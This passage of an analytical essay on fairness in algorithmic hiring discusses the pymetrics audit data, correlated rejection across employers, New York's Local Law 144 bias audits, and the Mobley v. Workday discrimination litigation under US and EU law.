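A gap at the screening stage doesn't establish that an employer broke the law, because the guidelines look first at everyone hired for a job, and later interviews could narrow or widen the gap. The gap doesn't establish unfairness either. An employer could defend it as job-related if the games predict performance and fewer Black applicants had the relevant traits, but if the games don't predict performance, thousands of Black applicants lost opportunities for no good reason.

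Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they could not tell these possibilities apart. The earlier auditors had not examined the question either. Evidence of validity is therefore missing for both the positions that passed and those that failed.

The failures are still better evidence than the passes. Every standard model had to pass the company's check before deployment, so a pass on similar data mostly shows that the company selected for passing. Fleisher's warning about news management applies here. A gap among real applicants appeared despite that selection, so it needs an explanation. For example, the model might have picked up a trait that varies between groups only in that applicant pool, or the employer might have chosen an unrepresentative set of employees.

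### Rejected everywhere

Equal selection rates at every position can hide another harm, which is that the same people may be rejected everywhere. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to the same four employers, and each employer recommends 50 men and 50 women. If the employers decide independently, all four will reject about six men and six women. If they all use the same model, that number rises to 50 men and 50 women. Every impact ratio is 1 in both cases. Error rates and predictive values can also be the same in both cases, since they are calculated for one employer at a time.

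Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company. An applicant rejected by one company would automatically be rejected by another using the same model, but this seldom happened because few people applied to both. Different models can also give similar results, especially since pymetrics stores an applicant's game data and reuses it for any application within 330 days.

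The researchers compared how often applicants were rejected for every position they applied to with a baseline that assumes each decision is independent. To calculate the baseline, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaged the results across applicants. For example, someone who applied to three positions with rejection rates of 30, 40 and 50 per cent would have a 6 per cent chance of being rejected for all three.

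However many positions people applied to, they were rejected by all of them more often than they would have been if each position had rejected applicants independently. Of people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected by all four. The figure would have been about 3 per cent if every position had independently rejected 42 per cent of its applicants, roughly the average. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected by all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this was about 20 people, compared with about 3,600 of those who applied to four.

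A small difference between people can produce this effect. Suppose half of all applicants have a 20 per cent chance of rejection on each application and the other half have a 64 per cent chance. The average is still 42 per cent. But after ten applications, 0.58 per cent of people will have been rejected every time, compared with 0.017 per cent if everyone had the average chance.

The difference between people might be legitimate. If some applicants are unsuited to most of the jobs, employers who judge them accurately and independently will all reject them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they don't know how good the applicants were.

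They argue that the shared vendor is still a likely cause, because the pattern is absent from the résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues. They treated résumés with the same name and certain other characteristics as one applicant, and found that 29 per cent of those who applied to four companies heard from none, compared with a baseline of 33 per cent. The results were consistent with independent decisions across all numbers of applications.

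This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and separate employers might well agree about them. A better comparison would follow the same real people through tools from several vendors.

The researchers also asked whether people could escape repeated rejection by applying more widely. They had pymetrics run the stored game data of 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then considered only models for jobs that a person might plausibly want. They included a model if it had assessed someone who also applied for one of the jobs that person had actually applied for.

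When they drew models at random from these plausible sets, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. But 84 per cent of people sent only one application to an employer that used pymetrics. Applicants who are recommended still have to get past a human recruiter.

### When does an arbitrary rejection become a wrong?

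Deborah Hellman and Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the study, had earlier argued that repeated rejection matters morally in a way that a single rejection does not. They begin with an employer who selects people arbitrarily, meaning by a method that serves the employer's own aims badly, such as interviewing only applicants with purple shoelaces. They argue that this is foolish but does not in itself wrong the applicants, because an employer has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. The employer would wrong them if it broke a promise about how it would choose, or rejected them because of their race.

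If many employers use the same arbitrary method, however, someone without purple shoelaces loses access to a large part of the job market. Excluding someone from such an important part of life needs a justification, which an arbitrary method lacks. Even a method that predicts well may not be sufficiently justified, because the only argument for it is that it helps the employers.

Machine learning makes such cases realistic, since a model can learn an accidental pattern in its training data. If the few graduates of some college in the data all happened to be poor workers, a model may give lower scores to everyone who went there. A pymetrics model may learn from as few as 50 employees described by dozens of features, so accidental patterns can easily arise.

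Someone who believes in formal equality of opportunity will reject the first step of the argument, because on that view an employer wrongs even a single applicant by judging her on her shoelaces, and repetition only makes the wrong worse. It is also unclear who owes the justification when many employers each reject the same person once. The vendor seems the most plausible choice, because it knows about all the rejections and could do something about them.

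The evidence from pymetrics shows only a limited form of the problem that concerns Creel and Hellman. Applicants could still apply to employers that used other tools, and none of the 939 people in the simulation was rejected by every model. The problem would be more serious if one vendor screened for most employers in an industry, or if competing vendors trained their models on the same data.

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to make rejections less uniform. Often several models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose Alice and Juan are both qualified, but one model rejects Alice and another rejects Juan. If four employers all use the first model, Alice has no chance. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each decision, her chance of being rejected by all four is one in 16, and so is Juan's. The total number of mistakes stays the same, but they no longer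 all fall on one person. This resembles the lottery that John Broome recommends for goods that can't be divided, and employers lose almost nothing by it if the models really are equally accurate.

### What to measure

An auditor should calculate impact ratios for each position from its actual applicants, and report them with the number of applicants, a significance test and the share of applicants whose race is unknown. Grouping positions by occupation isn't enough, because when Bommasani and colleagues did this, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants rose above 0.8 again in every occupational group except architecture and engineering. The auditor should also follow applicants through to the final hiring decision to see whether later stages reduce the gap.

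The more urgent need is evidence that the tool predicts performance. An employer could advance a small random sample of the people the tool would have rejected, hide the tool's recommendations from interviewers and managers, and later compare those hired with the other recruits. If 75 per cent of those hired from the sample do the job well, compared with 80 per cent of the recommended recruits, the tool adds little, and even a modest gap between groups would be hard to justify. With a large enough sample, the employer could also estimate how often the tool rejects qualified people from each group.

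Vendors can measure repeated rejection more easily than anyone else because they hold data from many employers. They could regularly count the people rejected from every position they apply for and compare this with the number expected if the rejections were independent. Before releasing a new model, they could run stored game data through it to see whether it mostly rejects people their other models already reject.

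They should also ask some people to play the games twice. If many of them move from "recommend" to "do not recommend", their rejections depended partly on how they played that day. An applicant who plays badly because she is ill or distracted would then have that result used in every application for the next 330 days.

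## New York City's bias audit law: what does a selection-rate ratio say about fairness?

The makers of pymetrics chose to compare groups' selection rates before releasing a model, and New York City now requires a similar comparison. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Under the law, employers may use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has calculated its impact ratios within the past year and the employer has published them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so readers of an audit have to judge for themselves how worrying a ratio of 0.9 or 0.6 is.

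### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially" to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters give the score the same weight as work experience is therefore outside the law, even if the score decides the outcome in many close cases.

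The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific position. Employers need no audit for software that scans a résumé bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The groups are the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories from a federal reporting form, and combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The groups do not include age or disability categories.

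For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The ratio of scoring rates can differ greatly from the ratio in the employer's actual decisions. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of women and 16% of men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

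An audit normally uses data from real applicants, which may come from several employers and different kinds of job. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and the city has set no requirements for it. Auditors may not guess anyone's race or sex. They must report how many people they left out because this information was missing, and they may omit the ratio for any group under 2 per cent of the data.

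One of the department's worked examples is an audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.33. An employer could publish this result and keep using the software. The department explains that the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

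Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, and tell them what it will assess. The notice has to include instructions for requesting an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

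### What employers have published

In 2024 Wright and colleagues reported on a systematic search for audits and notices, which found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Wright and colleagues did not conclude that most employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. They used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit could mean that a firm has no such software, has software that falls outside the law's definition, or is ignoring the law.

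Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours on their own search. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Of the 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

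Wright and colleagues found that 96 per cent of 386 published ratios were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings can both be true because a single audit can contain 20 or more ratios, some of them for tiny groups. In another of the department's examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The software selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

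Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, and the software selected s of the n known members of a group, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x).

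Suppose the software selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. If another 100 applicants are of unknown race and all of them are in fact Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent, and the ratio from 0.45 to 1.36. On this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones.

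About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores give every group roughly the same rate, so that audit would have produced much the same result whatever the software did.

The city has done little to check whether employers comply. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a note by a firm that conducts these audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found the enforcement "ineffective". His staff reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations, where the city had found one, according to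 RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A summary reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department struggled most when employers had not disclosed their use of AI. Applicants are best placed to complain, but without disclosure they don't know that software screened them.

The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, but the law's requirements seem not to have changed. The department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the same audit, publication and notice. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. Illinois has gone further, and its human rights law has explicitly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

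### Why want equal selection rates?

Better enforcement would produce more ratios, but we would still need a reason to want them near 1. One reason is the belief that ability is spread evenly across groups, so a process that detected it accurately would select from each group at the same rate. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls this assumption "we're all equal" and contrasts it with "what you see is what you get", the assumption that grades, test scores and other evidence accurately reflect the qualities an employer cares about. An employer can't easily tell from its records which assumption is true, because it sees those qualities only through the evidence.

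Suppose that 50 of 100 people in each group could do a job well. A test passes all 50 in group a but only 35 in group b, and rejects everyone else. The selection-rate ratio is 0.70, entirely because the test wrongly rejects 15 capable people in group b. Here the selection rates are a better guide than error rates calculated from performance ratings that also overlook those people's ability.

Equalising the rates would still be a poor remedy. If the employer selects another 15 people at random from the 65 whom the test rejected in group b, the ratio rises to 1.00, but the employer will find, on average, only three or four of the 15 capable people the test missed. The other 11 or 12 still lose a job they could have done.

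"We're all equal" can also be a moral assumption. The groups may really differ in their qualifications when they apply, but employers should treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as poor schools. This resembles Hellman's view that there is a reason not to compound injustice. This version of the assumption is more demanding for employers than the first, since they would sometimes have to hire less prepared people. That seems reasonable when a firm can train its recruits, but much less so when a badly prepared recruit would endanger others.

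In *It's the most fair thing to do*, Sarkar and Liem (2024) review earlier studies in which members of the public judged equal selection rates the fairest criterion for high-stakes decisions but preferred calibration for lending.

The main objection is that equal selection rates ignore qualifications. A company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another can still meet the criterion. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues pointed out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that an employer might even choose unqualified people from the second group on purpose, to justify excluding that group later. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, half of them qualified. The employer could select the 50 qualified people in group a and the 50 unqualified people in group b. The impact ratio would be 1.00, but the false negative rate would be zero in group a and 100 per cent in group b.

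Supporters can accept this and say that equal selection rates are necessary for fairness but not sufficient. That weaker claim is hard to defend when the applicant pool changes.

### How outreach can lower the ratio

Suppose an employer's software selects 50 of 100 applicants from group a and 45 of 100 from group b. The employer then advertises in places where more people from group b will see the job. Another 60 people from group b apply, and the software selects nine of them by the same standard as before. There is room for everyone it selects.

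| | Group a | Group b before outreach | Group b after outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| Selected | 50 | 45 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% | 33.75% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.675 |

Nobody has lost anything, and nine more people from group b have a chance of a job. Group b's share of those selected has risen from 47 to 52 per cent, yet the impact ratio has fallen well below 0.8. If the process was fair before, it is hard to see how the extra applications could have made it unfair, so a ratio above 0.8 can't be necessary for fairness.

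An employer worried about its published figures could select ten more people from group b, which would bring the ratio to exactly 0.80. It could instead select only 42 people from group a rather than 50, which would raise the ratio almost as much but help nobody. It could also stop the outreach, or make weaker candidates from group b less likely to apply, for example through the wording of its advertisements. If 20 of the 55 people whom the software originally rejected had never applied, group b's selection rate would have been 45 of 80, or 56 per cent, and group b would have appeared favoured. A city audit would not reveal this, because the law does not cover how people come to apply.

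Someone who believes that "we're all equal" can reasonably reply that the belief concerns the whole population, not just the people who apply. Even if the groups are identical in the population, outreach that attracts less experienced candidates can make the groups of applicants less alike. But this reply weakens the case for the ratio, because a person who wants group b to get its share of jobs should welcome the outreach even though it makes the published ratio worse.

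The lower ratio still gives the employer a reason to look at the 60 newcomers, of whom the software selected only nine (15 per cent). The ratio would be 0.675 however many of them could do the job. If only nine could, the software may have selected the right people. If 30 could, it rejected at least 21 capable people, perhaps because their careers differed from those in its training data.

### What recruiters do with the recommendations

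A tool's effect also depends on how people use its output. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied this at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photographs and sex hidden, and contact suitable candidates about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown the recruiters a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can examine or skip.

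The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. To assess the software alone, they calculated the ratio as if Jobindex had contacted the candidates at the top of its list.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
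| Recruiters who examined the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.876 |

Someone who audited only the software would report a ratio below 0.8, although recruiters who used it contacted women and men at more similar rates than recruiters who didn't. The gap between the two groups is 0.041. (Kaya and Bogers give it as 0.063, the gap for candidates found after examining the list.) Kaya and Bogers suggest that scrutiny helps, since the ratio rose at each step from the candidates recruiters saw to those they clicked on and then to those they contacted.

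Recruiters chose when to examine the list, often based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so differences between vacancies could explain part of the gap. However, the software's own ratio was only slightly higher, at 0.710, for the vacancies where recruiters examined its list, which is some evidence against this explanation.

It is also unclear whether a higher ratio was fairer. Kaya and Bogers compared the people contacted with everyone whose CV was available, not with those qualified for each vacancy. When they compared people within the same field, men still had the advantage in 85 per cent of 87 fields, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women. But two people in the same field can differ greatly in experience, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. Candidates on the more equal lists were not less likely to respond positively, which is the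 best sign that those lists were no worse.

New York's law would not require an audit of a system like this, because the recruiters search a database instead of assessing applicants. Its rules would also have prohibited part of the analysis, because Kaya and Bogers inferred many people's sex from their first names.

Human decisions can also widen a gap. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where risk scores benefited white defendants more than Black defendants. After the scores were introduced, judges in mostly white rural counties increased releases more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Within the same county, the increase was similar for both races. No one could have predicted this gap by auditing the scores alone.

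### Is it a category error to call an algorithm fair?

Narayanan draws the more radical conclusion from such cases that asking whether an algorithm is fair is effectively a category error. If fairness is a statistical property of an algorithm, he argues, it has little to do with justice. If it is a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its staff and the people they judge, then nobody can assess it by looking at the algorithm.

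Hiring is one of his main examples. He knows of no vendor that has let outsiders audit whether its machine-learning product predicts job performance. The few independent tests are discouraging. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview, a tool called Retorio gave the same candidate a much higher score. If men and women were equally likely to sit in front of bookshelves, this fault would leave the impact ratio at 1.

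Narayanan thinks such tools also harm people in ways that comparisons between groups overlook. The tools make applicants perform for a machine and guess what will earn a good score. Employers use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the kind of psychologists and engineers who build them. Statistics about one tool can't reveal that inequality. He would prefer to give applicants explanations and a way to appeal, and to improve the whole hiring process, for instance through outreach to underrepresented groups. As the example above shows, outreach can lower the ratio that New York requires employers to publish.

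Narayanan is right that a model nobody uses treats nobody unfairly, and that the same model could be part of a fair or an unfair process. But its statistics can still be relevant. When an employer rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading their applications, the software's output is the employer's decision at that stage. Bommasani and colleagues could therefore learn something about how real applicants fared by calculating ratios for each position. Narayanan accepts that fairness metrics can be diagnostics that help people detect a discriminatory system, as long as nobody treats them as targets. His position is close to Fleisher's view that the criteria are evidence.

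His criticism of how companies use audits is harder to answer. He argues that vendors gain good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. Gerchick and colleagues found examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The law sets no passing standard, so the auditor must have used its own.

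### What an audit report would have to add

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't settle how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. A useful report would name the position, the software version and the cut-off the employer actually used. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of the audits they collected. A report should also show how far each ratio could move if applicants whose race or sex is unknown were included. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public repository that preserves old audits, because some employers had replaced theirs with new ones at the same web address.

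It should then follow applicants beyond the software. Suppose the employer in the outreach example published these figures:

| Stage | Group a | Group b | Impact ratio for group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 160 | |
| Selected by the software | 50 | 54 | 0.675 |
| Interviewed | 30 | 40 | 0.83 |
| Hired | 10 | 16 | 1.00 |

Applicants from both groups had the same one-in-ten chance of a job. This would reassure someone who cares about how jobs are distributed, but it would not help a capable person from group b whom the software rejected before any interviewer saw her application. Readers of the audit would also need to know how the employer found its applicants and whether that had changed since the last audit. Otherwise they couldn't tell the effect of outreach from the effect of the software treating group b worse.

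Most of all, the report would need evidence that the software identifies people who can do the job, and does so about as well in each group. Before designing their study, Sarkar and Liem interviewed professionals in the Netherlands and learned that organisations could not monitor how rejected candidates fared, partly because European privacy law prevents them from keeping applicants' data without consent. They therefore left out every criterion that depends on false negatives. Advancing a random sample of low scorers, as suggested for pymetrics, would provide some of the missing evidence. Even good evidence would not settle whether a gap in selection rates is legally justified, because that also depends on factors such as the available alternatives.

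Finally, auditors should look at more groups. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) surveyed 246 Danish job seekers, of whom 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. They most often suspected that age was the cause. New York's law doesn't require ratios by age, so an employer could publish a ratio of 1.00 for every group the law covers while its software rejected everyone over 50.

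## Mobley v. Workday: what a discrimination claim needs beyond group statistics

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software centres on age, which New York's audits leave out. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. He alleged that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegation, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

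### A hundred rejections

The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out Mobley's allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and he had been rejected every time. He had a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and experience in finance, IT support and customer service. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that nobody had read his application. Some employers also required personality tests, and he alleged that people with depression or anxiety do worse on them.

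The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claims of indirect discrimination proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting a hundred similar, qualified applicants.

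The comparison overstates the strength of Mobley's evidence, because a hundred applicants would have a hundred different résumés, whereas anything unappealing in his own résumé could have counted against him every time. We also can't tell from his rejections whether race, age or disability made the difference. Long runs of rejections aren't rare. If each application independently has a 3 per cent chance of leading to an interview, about 5 per cent of people who send 100 applications will get no interviews. If the chance is 1 per cent, 37 per cent will get none. Mobley's record justified a closer look at the software, but proving the claim would take data on many other applicants.

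Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. Mobley argued that the company knew about its tools' effects, but under binding precedent, knowing that a policy will harm a group does not amount to intending that harm. A vendor that notices a gap and does nothing might show the disrespect that Eidelson considers wrong, but American law would still usually treat the case as indirect discrimination.

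### Can a software company discriminate?

The discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that they did not apply to it because it only sells software, but Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She said the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent if an employer used the program to sort people by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do take part in that decision, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

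Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the vendor were not liable either, it seems nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Creel and Hellman left open who must justify a rejection that many employers repeat, and the ruling partly answers that question. But an agent is responsible only for what employers have delegated to it, and Workday disputes that they have delegated anything important. A spokesperson told HR Dive that the company's customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

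### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to sue together as a "collective", which people have to opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending that they be hired. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. More than 15,000 people have joined.

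Some of the applicants were surely unqualified for the jobs they wanted. Lin held that this was no reason to exclude them, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, not losing the job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court decides who gets damages. At the outset, the law is therefore closer to equal selection rates than to equal error rates, under which only qualified applicants would count as harmed by a rejection. Someone who believes in formal equality of opportunity can accept the ruling, since on that view the wrong lies in how the employer assessed people. The ruling fits less well with the view that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, since an applicant who would have lost to better candidates anyway has lost little.

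Workday also objected that its tools' effects would vary by employer. Lin replied that if all the employers used the same recommendation system, the plaintiffs could use statistics to prove its net effect, even if some employers showed no gap. Pooled figures can mislead, as the pymetrics data showed, but they seem appropriate if the challenged practice is one nationwide system. If employers instead configured hundreds of different systems, an analyst should examine each one separately.

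Several later rulings also went against Workday. In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can sue for indirect age discrimination, as Bussing recounts in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite. Law360 reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal this point immediately. On June 22, 2026, she declined to dismiss claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

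On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject proposed class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says would cover millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused any disparity, and did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

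Workday also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This makes the applicants' stories poor evidence of what the software did, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect. If the software raised older applicants' rejection rate from 90 to 95 per cent, for example, almost all of them would report a rejection from either kind of employer, even though the software had halved their chance of success.

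The missing ages are a more serious problem. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years to identify people who might belong to the collective, and an expert could also use them to estimate selection rates. But mistakes about people's ages tend to shrink the estimated gap between the groups. Suppose a tool recommends 60 per cent of younger applicants and 42 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.70. If the groups are the same size and the expert misclassifies a random 20 per cent of each, the estimated rates are 56.4 and 45.6 per cent, a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule.

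### The steps of the claim

American courts have recognised claims of indirect discrimination since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. It also required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for jobs in its better-paid departments. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men. The Supreme Court held that even an employer that doesn't intend to discriminate may not use such requirements unless they relate to job performance. Employees without a diploma who already worked in the better-paid departments had continued to do well, which suggested that the work didn't require one.

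Congress wrote the steps of the claim into Title VII in 1991:

| Step | Who must prove it | What statistics can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses a particular practice | Applicant | Little, since this depends on what the software did and how the employer used it |
| The practice causes a disparity | Applicant | The size of the disparity and whether chance could explain it, but its cause only with a suitable comparison |
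| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | How well scores predict performance, but not how much prediction is enough |
| A less harmful alternative exists, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Applicant | How the alternative compares in predictions and selection rates, but not whether the employer refused it |

An applicant who proves the first two steps can win if the employer fails to prove the third. If the employer does prove it, the applicant can still win by proving the last.

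The impact ratio therefore addresses only part of the second step, and Workday's filings show how hard the rest can be. According to Bot Mutiny, the filings name three disputed features, which two companies built and trained on different data. One compares a résumé with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. If one feature favoured younger people and another favoured older people, their combined results might show no gap.

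Establishing the cause requires a comparison with what would have happened without the software. Suppose that some employers interviewed 20 per cent of younger applicants and 18 per cent of older applicants before they turned on a feature of the software, and 20 and 13 per cent afterwards. The ratio of the older applicants' interview rate to the younger applicants' rate fell from 0.90 to 0.65. If the ratio stayed at 0.90 over the same period at similar employers that never used the feature, the software is a likely cause. If it fell there too, something else probably changed, such as who was applying.

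Plaintiffs may be unable to get useful figures even when they exist. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its products rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found. The privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also weakens any public assurance based on the tests.

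In age cases, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act gives employers a different defence, a "reasonable factor other than age". The employer must prove this factor, but it need not be a business necessity. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a city had given proportionally larger raises to junior police officers, who were mostly younger, to bring their pay into line with that of nearby forces. The Supreme Court found this reasonable and did not ask whether the city could have reached its goal in a way that was better for older officers. A plaintiff who shows that another tool would predict just as well and reject fewer people could therefore win a race case, but might not win an age case with identical statistics.

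### Washington and Brussels

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the law on indirect discrimination, known as disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcing it low priority. The EEOC had earlier supported Mobley, citing guidance that was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025, the agency told its offices to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion goes further in the same direction.

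An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Mobley's case continues. If courts adopted the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, his race claim would become much harder to win, but the age, disability and California claims rest on other statutes. For most rejected applicants, the EEOC's withdrawal may matter more than any dispute about doctrine, because few can afford to investigate a vendor themselves.

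European Union law has a broader test of justification than American law. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Because the test says "would", a claimant does not always need figures showing past harm. Once she has made a plausible case, the employer has to show that the rule was necessary, including that a less harmful one would not have worked. In the United States, the applicant has to identify the alternative herself. Suppose a tool very slightly improves the quality of a firm's recruits but excludes many older applicants. An American court might accept the firm's reasons as reasonable, while a European court could find the tool disproportionate.

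The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to sick leave in *HK Danmark* (2013). A Danish law let employers dismiss workers at short notice after 120 days of paid sick leave within a year. The Court reasoned that disabled workers run a greater risk of reaching that limit, because they can have illnesses related to their disability as well as the illnesses anyone might have. The rule could therefore be indirect discrimination, and the Danish court had to decide whether it went further than necessary to achieve its aims.

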